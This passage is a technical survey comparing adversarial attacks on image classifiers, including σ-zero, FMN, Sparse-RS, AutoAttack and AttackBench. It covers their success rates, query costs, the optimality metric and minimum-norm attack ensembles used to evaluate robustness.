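Compared with FMN, σ-zero changes 38% to 63% fewer values in these rows, takes 24% to 79% longer and uses up to 27% more memory. Brendel-Bethge comes closer to σ-zero on perturbation size, especially on the network with $\ell_1$ training, but is 31 to 196 times slower on ImageNet. Cinà and colleagues ran the older attacks with their default settings. Tuning improved FMN considerably under $\ell_\infty$, so better settings might narrow the gap here too, although σ-zero also used one configuration throughout.

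Brendel-Bethge's results depended heavily on its starting point. The column above shows runs that started from a real image of another class. With the software's default start, the attack often stopped early because it had failed to find a misclassified image. On the CIFAR-10 network with $\ell_\infty$ training, the default start succeeded on 14.7% of images with perturbations of any size, and the model had already misclassified 10.3% before the attack. Starting from an image of another class raised success to 100%. On the MNIST network, the default start did much better, with a median of 18 changes compared with 89 when starting from an image of another class. σ-zero doesn't require this choice because it starts from the original image.

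In the preprint, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) also limited every attack to 100 iterations. σ-zero still found an adversarial example for every image on all the networks, and on the CIFAR-10 network with $\ell_\infty$ training its median rose only from 11 to 16. On that network, FMN failed on 19% of images, and PDPGD's median rose from 63 to 2,421. σ-zero also works well even with poor settings. Its median stayed between 12 and 14 on one CIFAR-10 network and between 5 and 7 on an ImageNet network when $\sigma$ varied between 0.1 and $10^{-7}$ and the initial $\tau$ between 0 and 0.5.

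### Where random search does better

The ranking of the attacks changes with more computation. On the CIFAR-10 network with $\ell_\infty$ training, Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with Sparse-RS, a fixed-budget attack that swaps changed values at random and keeps a swap only if it helps. With 2,000 passes and at most 24 changes, σ-zero fooled the model on 77.1% of images and Sparse-RS on 72.5%. With 10,000 passes, Sparse-RS succeeded on 82.9% and σ-zero on 80.9%, although Sparse-RS uses no gradients.

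The November 2026 results in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* are less favourable to σ-zero. They count whole pixels, each with three colour values, and give every attack 10,000 iterations. The table shows the share of images that each attack left correctly classified:

| Networks | Pixels allowed | σ-zero | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | 20 | 19–37% | 5–14% | 3–12% |
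| Five ImageNet networks | 50 | 6–37% | 3–28% | 3–26% |

Sparse-AutoAttack runs Sparse-RS and two gradient attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. On ImageNet, σ-zero came close to it on three of the five networks and slightly beat it on one (6.9% against 7.6%). The comparison probably puts σ-zero at a disadvantage, because its objective counts each colour value separately, so changing all three values of one pixel is no better than changing three values in different pixels. σ-zero is also designed to minimise the number of changes rather than to succeed within a fixed number of them.

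GRS, the paper's own attack, uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap but keeps a swap only if the loss improves. When it accepted every proposal, as σ-zero accepts every step, it left 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more images unbroken on five CIFAR-10 test settings. A sparse attack can therefore use an unreliable gradient as long as it checks each move. However, GRS must be given the number of pixels in advance, so a robustness curve would take a separate run for each number.

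### Equal l1 size, different shapes

Attacks sometimes minimise the $\ell_1$ norm instead of the $\ell_0$ norm because it avoids the flat gradient of $\ell_0$ and tends to favour sparse perturbations. However, this can change many more values than necessary. On the CIFAR-10 network with $\ell_1$ training, EAD, the $\ell_1$ relative of Carlini-Wagner, changed a median of 800 values, while σ-zero changed 32. The optimiser also affects sparsity. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared APGD under $\ell_1$ with a different optimiser under an almost identical norm ($p = 1.01$), and APGD changed more values on most networks.

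A perturbation with an $\ell_1$ norm of 4 can change four values by 1 each or 1,020 values by 1/255 each. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether attacks need large changes to individual values. They kept the $\ell_1$ limit and added a cap $c$ on the change to each value. With a limit of 4 and a cap of 32/255, a perturbation that reaches the $\ell_1$ limit must change at least 32 values.

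They added the cap to FMN and to two fixed-budget attacks, APGD and SLIDE, by changing only the projection. Like FMN's, the new projection shrinks every change by the same amount, but it also cuts each one to the cap and the pixel limits. It chooses the amount of shrinkage so that the total after cutting meets the $\ell_1$ limit. For an allowed size of 0.3, FMN's usual projection turned $(0.3, -0.4, 0.02)$ into $(0.1, -0.2, 0)$. With a cap of 0.15 the result is $(0.15, -0.15, 0)$, which moves 0.05 from the second value to the first. Clipping the uncapped result to 0.15 would give $(0.1, -0.15, 0)$ and leave that 0.05 unused.

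For each attack and network, Shirian and colleagues considered six caps and chose the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate. Each cell gives that cap in units of 1/255, then the success rates without and with it. The $\ell_1$ limit was 4 for CIFAR and 20 for ImageNet.

| Network (ordinary training) | APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16; 96.0%, 92.7% | 32; 90.8%, 88.6% | 16; 96.0%, 92.3% |
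| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8; 96.9%, 93.0% | 32; 89.3%, 88.1% | 16; 96.4%, 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8; 97.5%, 93.9% | 32; 93.3%, 91.8% | 8; 96.2%, 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2; 97.4%, 98.3% | 8; 91.4%, 87.3% | 2; 92.2%, 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4; 89.0%, 85.0% | 8; 86.3%, 83.4% | 8; 89.7%, 88.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4; 63.5%, 67.3% | 8; 71.1%, 68.3% | 16; 76.0%, 74.0% |

A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 settings, and the median share of success kept was 97%. The selection rule guarantees at least 95%, so the tightness of the caps is more informative, and 11 of the 18 were 8/255 or tighter. The typical largest change fell by 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled.

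Shirian and colleagues reran APGD without a cap, setting its $\ell_1$ budget to the exact size of each successful capped perturbation. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the largest change had a median of 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. The uncapped runs succeeded on 97% of these images, so perturbations of equal $\ell_1$ size but very different shape fooled the same network.

Success in the table is relative to each attack's own uncapped run, which can be weak. On ViT-B/16, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search missed many adversarial examples.

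Adversarially trained networks gave more mixed results. On a CIFAR-10 network with $\ell_1$ training, APGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255, though it had fooled the network on only 8.7% of images without the cap. On two transformers with $\ell_\infty$ training, APGD kept less than 95% of its success under every cap tested. $\ell_\infty$ training protects against small changes everywhere, so an $\ell_1$ attack probably has to rely on a few large ones.

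### Clipping a finished perturbation

The cap worked only when the attack obeyed it during the search. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255, Shirian and colleagues compared a capped search with clipping the finished result of an uncapped one:

| Attack | Clipped afterwards | Capped during the search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% | 45.5 points |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% | 88.1 points |

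The linear example shows the cause. Without the pixel limits, its smallest $\ell_1$ perturbation is $(0, -0.5)$. Clipping this to a cap of 0.3 leaves a margin of 0.8, so the model classifies the input correctly again. A search that accounts for the cap lowers the second value by 0.3 and the first by 0.267, which reaches the boundary. Clipping probably hurts FMN more than APGD because FMN stops as close to the boundary as it can, so removing almost any of the perturbation undoes the misclassification. APGD uses its whole perturbation budget to make the model as wrong as possible, so its perturbation can lose a little and still cause a misclassification.

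It seems to follow that a finished perturbation is often a bad starting point for a search with different constraints, though Shirian and colleagues did not test this. If the perturbation has to be cut to fit the new constraints, the image may no longer be adversarial, and the smallest perturbations are the most likely to fail. Brendel-Bethge could not start from an image that is no longer adversarial, while FMN could use it only as an ordinary first iterate.

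Measuring an adversarial image in a different norm without adding a cap leaves it misclassified but can make its distance useless as a bound. An $\ell_2$ attack may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, which is the largest possible $\ell_0$ size, and a sparse perturbation that turns one black pixel white has the largest possible $\ell_\infty$ size. Running the fast attack under the new constraints is therefore likely to give a better starting point than converting an old result. Starting a new search from the clipped image might still help, but the experiment only compared clipping with a fresh search and did not test this.

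## Current comparisons with AutoAttack and between attacks

Most of the figures cited so far come from papers that introduce an attack. AttackBench (2025) and *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) instead run many attacks under the same rules. *Adversarial Frontiers* also compares combinations of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, the usual way to measure robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size.

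### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because many published defences had failed as soon as someone tested them properly. The user supplies a network, a norm and a perturbation size, and has nothing to tune. AutoAttack then runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. **APGD-CE** maximises the cross-entropy loss for 100 iterations and accepts any wrong label.
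2. **APGD-T** aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, with 100 iterations per class.
3. **FAB-T**, the targeted version of FAB, does the same.
4. **Square** changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it helps. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 forward passes.

APGD is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. The first step size is twice the allowed perturbation size, so 16/255 for a limit of 8/255. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks its progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. It then returns to the best point found so far. As a result, the run explores widely at first and later searches near its best point.

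APGD-T uses a targeted version of the DLR loss. For a target class $t$, it maximises

$$-\frac{f_y(x') - f_t(x')}{f_{(1)}(x') - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f_{(3)}(x') + f_{(4)}(x')\right)},$$

where $f_{(1)}$, $f_{(3)}$ and $f_{(4)}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Like ALMA's ratio, it does not depend on the scale of the scores.

An image that withstands all four attacks takes roughly 200 passes for APGD-CE, 1,800 for APGD-T, 2,700 for FAB-T and 5,000 for Square, or about 9,700 in total. An image that APGD-CE breaks takes at most about 200. AutoAttack therefore needs many more passes on robust networks, and more than half of them go to Square.

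### How much each attack adds

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. Its estimate of robust accuracy was lower than the published one in all but one case, and more than 10 percentage points lower in 13 cases. The attacks failed on different networks, as these estimates under $\ell_\infty$ show:

| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
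| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient obfuscation | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10, a defence that resists cross-entropy | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

APGD-T was the most reliable of AutoAttack's four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind, Square up to 70 and FAB-T up to 59. The attacks can also succeed on different images on the same network. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the best single attack left 29.1% of images correctly classified, and all four together left 26.9%.

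For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the later attacks add almost nothing. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, recorded the share of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images misclassified after each attack, together with the average number of queries up to that point:

| After | WideResNet, adversarial training | ResNet-18, gradient obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6%; 196 | 65.6%; 142 |
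| APGD-T | 32.2%; 1,440 | 76.7%; 610 |
| FAB-T | 32.2%; 3,290 | 76.7%; 1,210 |
| Square | 32.2%; 6,683 | 86.3%; 1,766 |

On the WideResNet, adding FAB-T and Square more than quadrupled the number of queries but broke no further images. The results were similar on two other robust networks. On the network with obfuscated gradients, Square broke almost 10% more of the images, so dropping it is safe only if the gradients are known to be useful.

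Melis and colleagues also switched off AutoAttack's random starts, so each attack began at the original image. On the three ordinary robust networks, this changed the final result by at most 0.1 points.

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It is still widely used. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it at several $\ell_\infty$ perturbation sizes, which gives a rough robustness curve but requires a full run for each point.

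### AttackBench and its optimality score

For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' code. They attacked five CIFAR-10 networks with all 10,000 test images and four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images.

Code wrapped around each network counts the passes and enforces the limit of 2,000 per image. Once an attack reaches the limit, this wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but can make no more progress. Carlini-Wagner had to fit its whole search over $c$ into this limit.

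The reference is the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Cinà and colleagues compare the area under each attack's robustness curve with the area under the reference curve:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A^\star}.$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy without an attack, $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest distance in the reference, and $A$ and $A^\star$ are the areas under the two curves from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. An attack that finds no adversarial examples within $\varepsilon_0$ scores zero.

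Suppose that two attacks find these distances for five images, where the network already misclassifies image 1:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The accuracy without an attack is 0.8 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.8, so their product is 0.64. The area under a curve equals the average distance, with any distance above 0.8 counted as 0.8. This gives 0.42 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.38 for the reference, and the scores are

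$$\text{A: } \frac{0.64-0.42}{0.64-0.38} \approx 84.6\%, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.64-0.40}{0.64-0.38} \approx 92.3\%.$$

B scores higher although its average distance is larger (0.48 against 0.42), because its poor result on image 5 does not lower its score. The image that sets $\varepsilon_0$ cannot raise or lower any attack's score.

Adding a sixth image for which both attacks find a distance of 4 raises the limit $\varepsilon_0$ from 0.8 to 4. A's score rises to 98.6% and B's to 96.5%, so this one very robust image makes both attacks look almost perfect and reverses their order. A score of 99% therefore doesn't mean that perturbations are within 1% of the smallest known, and scores from different networks are hard to compare.

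The reference is also only the best result from the attacks tried. If they all miss the same closer adversarial example, the score doesn't reflect it. The networks in AttackBench are too large for the exact solver that Marro and Lombardi used to check their pool of attacks.

### Attacks that ranked first

Cinà and colleagues rank the attacks by average optimality over the networks:

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
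|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD |
| $\ell_2$ | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| $\ell_\infty$ | APGD-T, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | APGD-T |

The clearest winner is σ-zero. Cinà, a leader of the project, had helped develop it, and Rony, another leader, had developed DDN, but all attacks ran with default settings under the same limit, and anyone can rerun the benchmark. APGD's high rankings are more surprising, because it is a fixed-budget attack and had to split its passes among ten perturbation sizes. It was also slower. Under $\ell_1$ on ImageNet, it scored 98.0% in 1,086 seconds, while PDPGD scored 97.3% in 339 seconds.

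The averages hide large differences between networks. These are $\ell_2$ scores on CIFAR-10:

| Network | DDN | APGD | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 81.1% | 82.8% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 98.0% | 96.6% | 62.5% |
| Gradient obfuscation | 83.2% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6% | 96.0% | 98.4% |

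DDN and APGD tied on average but had different weaknesses. ALMA scored highest on the network with extra data and tied for the highest score on the ordinary one, but it missed the top five because it did poorly elsewhere. No attack was best everywhere, and Cinà and colleagues conclude that combining several would give better estimates.

Carlini-Wagner did better than its age and reputation for slowness suggest, scoring 96.0% on the ordinary network within 2,000 passes, less than three points behind the best attack.

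Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and all the first-place attacks reduce the step size during the run. Momentum and optimisers such as Adam are less common among them.

### Same attack, different code

Two implementations of one attack can differ more than two different attacks do:

| Attack and setting | Higher score | Lower score |
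|---|---|---|
| APGD, $\ell_1$, CIFAR-10 average | 90.9%, original code | 25.6%, ART |
| APGD, $\ell_\infty$, ImageNet average | 97.0%, AdvLib | 39.1%, original code |
| FMN, $\ell_2$, CIFAR-10 network with extra data | 96.4%, original code | 48.0%, Foolbox |
| DDN, $\ell_2$, confidence-calibrated CIFAR-10 network | 98.0%, AdvLib without rounding | 82.4%, AdvLib's standard version |

ART's version of APGD makes five random starts at each perturbation size instead of one, so it runs out of passes before it reaches the smaller sizes. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version uses the DLR loss and the original uses cross-entropy. DDN's drop in performance probably comes from rounding pixels to 256 levels. Cinà and colleagues don't explain the result for FMN.

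The Brendel-Bethge attack is among the worst in the benchmark, with average scores of 31% to 38% on CIFAR-10, but these scores are weak evidence of how well it follows the boundary. On the ordinary network under $\ell_2$, the Foolbox version averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes, and its final success rate was 5.4%, evidently because it failed to find a misclassified input to start from. On the confidence-calibrated network under $\ell_\infty$, where it succeeded on 92% of the images, it scored 90.7%. The original code could not be used instead because it crashes unless every image in the batch has an adversarial starting point.

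Some low scores in the benchmark look wrong. The TorchAttacks version of APGD made only one forward pass per image on the ordinary network, so it cannot have changed any image. Its $\ell_2$ optimality should be zero by the metric's definition, but the benchmark lists 66.2%. The scores of implementations that mostly failed are unreliable, but this doesn't affect the top attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image.

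### A pool of seven attacks

AttackBench tests attacks one at a time and gives each the same number of passes. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a total number of queries among several minimum-norm attacks. Their pool contains FMN and PDPGD for all four norms, APGD-min for all but $\ell_0$, ALMA for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, DDN and PDGD for $\ell_2$, and σ-zero for $\ell_0$.

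APGD-min is a new attack that needs only one run, because it adjusts the allowed perturbation size as FMN does. Its step size rises and falls with the allowed perturbation size. At its checkpoints, APGD-min can halve the step size and restart from the closest adversarial example it has found so far.

Each attack in the pool ran for up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues also ran targeted versions against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. They used five random restarts for every attack except ALMA and DDN. They recorded the best distance every ten queries, so they could work out what a shorter run would have achieved without rerunning the attack.

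### Sharing out the queries

They used 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They built the combinations, which they call ensembles, using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13.

There are far too many possible ensembles to try them all, so Scionis and colleagues used a greedy procedure. It starts with no queries assigned. At each step, it gives one run more queries, in a multiple of 100, choosing the run and the increase that raise average optimality on the 17 networks the most per added query. For example, if 100 more queries for FMN would raise the average by 0.2 points and 1,000 for a new restart of σ-zero would raise it by 1 point, the procedure gives FMN the 100 queries, because that gains 0.002 points per query instead of 0.001. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best possible division of queries.

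The procedure stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, and each larger ensemble contains the smaller one. The table adds up all the runs of each attack:

| Norm | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero 3,200; PDPGD 600; FMN 200 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| $\ell_1$ | APGD-min 2,900; PDPGD 800; FMN 300 | APGD-min 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| $\ell_2$ | APGD-min 1,600; PDGD 1,400; ALMA 1,000 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGD-min 2,900 |
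| $\ell_\infty$ | APGD-min 3,200; FMN 800 | APGD-min 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

DDN appears in none of these ensembles, although it ranked first under $\ell_2$ in AttackBench. A strong attack adds little to an ensemble if the others already find equally close examples on the same images. ALMA did badly on some networks in AttackBench, but it is still worth including because other attacks succeed where it fails.

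APGD-min receives three quarters of the queries under $\ell_1$ and more than 60% under $\ell_\infty$, which is good evidence that it was worth adding. In the ensembles of 12,000 queries, 72% to 85% of the queries go to restarts and targeted runs. After several hundred queries, starting again from a different point or targeting a different class usually helps more than continuing the same run.

### Against AutoAttack over the whole curve

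AutoAttack tests one perturbation size and returns no minimum distances, so it has no robustness curve of its own. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes per network and drew straight lines between the results. The next table gives average optimality on the 13 held-out networks, then the number of networks on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack:

| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries |
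|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 97.83% | 97.83%; 8 of 13 | 98.94%; 13 of 13 |
| $\ell_2$ | 97.14% | 98.83%; 12 of 13 | 99.56%; 12 of 13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 99.23% | 99.29%; 9 of 13 | 99.57%; 10 of 13 |

With 12,000 queries, AutoAttack scored higher than the ensemble in four of the 39 comparisons, all narrowly. Under $\ell_2$, it scored 99.99% to the ensemble's 99.95% on a CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse perturbations. Under $\ell_\infty$, it was ahead by 0.03 points on one CIFAR-10 network and by 0.06 and 0.18 points on two ImageNet networks. AutoAttack has no $\ell_0$ version; the ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% under that norm.

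Scionis and colleagues stress that the $\ell_2$ ensemble needs only 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack uses up to 7,566. That maximum comes from one of the 17 networks used to build the ensembles. On the 13 held-out networks, AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 queries, averaging about 4,300, and it used fewer than 4,000 on six of them. But these figures are for a single perturbation size. The ten runs behind AutoAttack's curve must have taken tens of thousands of queries per image on most of the networks, whereas a single run of the ensemble produces its whole curve.

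Interpolating with straight lines can introduce error. Where a robustness curve is convex, a line between two points on it lies above the curve and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is, while a concave curve has the opposite effect. Under $\ell_\infty$, eight of the 13 differences at 12,000 queries are below 0.3 points, so the interpolation could have determined which attack looked stronger in some of those comparisons. Most of the $\ell_2$ differences are too large for that.

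The choice of reference matters less here than in AttackBench, because AutoAttack and the ensemble share the same reference on a given network. It affects the apparent size of the gap between them but can hardly change which is ahead. However, the reference contains only attacks from the pool, so an ensemble built from the same pool will naturally come close to it, and a score of 99.57% doesn't prove that the perturbations are nearly minimal.

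The ensembles did about as well on the held-out networks as on the others, with a gap of less than 0.4 points. That is encouraging, but nine of the 13 held-out networks come from the same paper or code collection as a network used to build the ensembles, so they are not entirely new cases.

### At AutoAttack's own perturbation sizes

AutoAttack is designed for a single fixed perturbation size, so a comparison at that size is fairer to it and needs no interpolation. Scionis and colleagues used the standard sizes, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$. The table gives AutoAttack's average number of queries on the held-out networks and the average difference in estimated robust accuracy. A negative difference means the ensemble broke more images.

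| Norm | AutoAttack's queries | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries | Matched or beaten at 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1,565 | +0.9 points | −0.6 points | 10 of 13 |
| $\ell_2$ | 4,322 | −1.0 points | −1.5 points | 13 of 13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 5,062 | +0.3 points | +0.2 points | 5 of 13 |

Under $\ell_2$, the ensemble outperforms AutoAttack with about the same number of queries. Most of this advantage comes from three ImageNet networks, on which it lowered the robust accuracy estimate by 3.9 to 4.8 points. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the improvement never exceeded 1.5 points. Under $\ell_1$, the ensemble gains 0.6 points but uses almost eight times as many queries as AutoAttack. Under $\ell_\infty$, the norm that benchmarks use most, AutoAttack is still slightly better and uses less than half as many queries as the large ensemble.

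The ensemble uses its full query budget on every image because it searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation. In this test, it could use fewer queries by skipping images for which it has already found an adversarial example within the chosen perturbation size, as AutoAttack does.

The ensembles also lack a gradient-free attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles cannot properly evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients, and Square contributes the most to AutoAttack on these defences. Replacing AutoAttack with one of these ensembles would be risky when evaluating an unfamiliar defence.

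### Rankings that depend on the size and the norm

The ranking of the defences also depends on the perturbation size, because robustness curves can cross. When Scionis and colleagues varied the perturbation size in AutoAttack, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places under $\ell_2$, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two under $\ell_\infty$.

They propose ranking networks by the area under the whole curve instead. For each image they take the largest distance that any network achieves, plot the curve of a hypothetical defence with those distances, and divide each network's area by the area under that curve. The order hardly changed between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, so the small ensemble is usually enough for a ranking. The order did change with the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under $\ell_\infty$, with 87.7%, ranked 13th under $\ell_0$, 14th under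 $\ell_1$ and 16th under $\ell_2$.

### Random restarts, not adversarial starting points

None of the seven attacks in the pool needs an adversarial starting point. Pintor and colleagues list this as an advantage of FMN, and Brendel-Bethge's failures in AttackBench show why it is convenient. FMN can start from an adversarial point, but in the ensembles it starts from the original image or a random perturbation of it, like the other attacks.

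The runs don't use each other's results either. When they finish, the ensemble keeps the closest adversarial example for each image. Only APGD-min reuses an adversarial example, when it returns to its own best one at a checkpoint. Scionis and colleagues mention that starting new runs from the results of earlier ones would reduce the computation needed to build the reference, but they leave this for future work.
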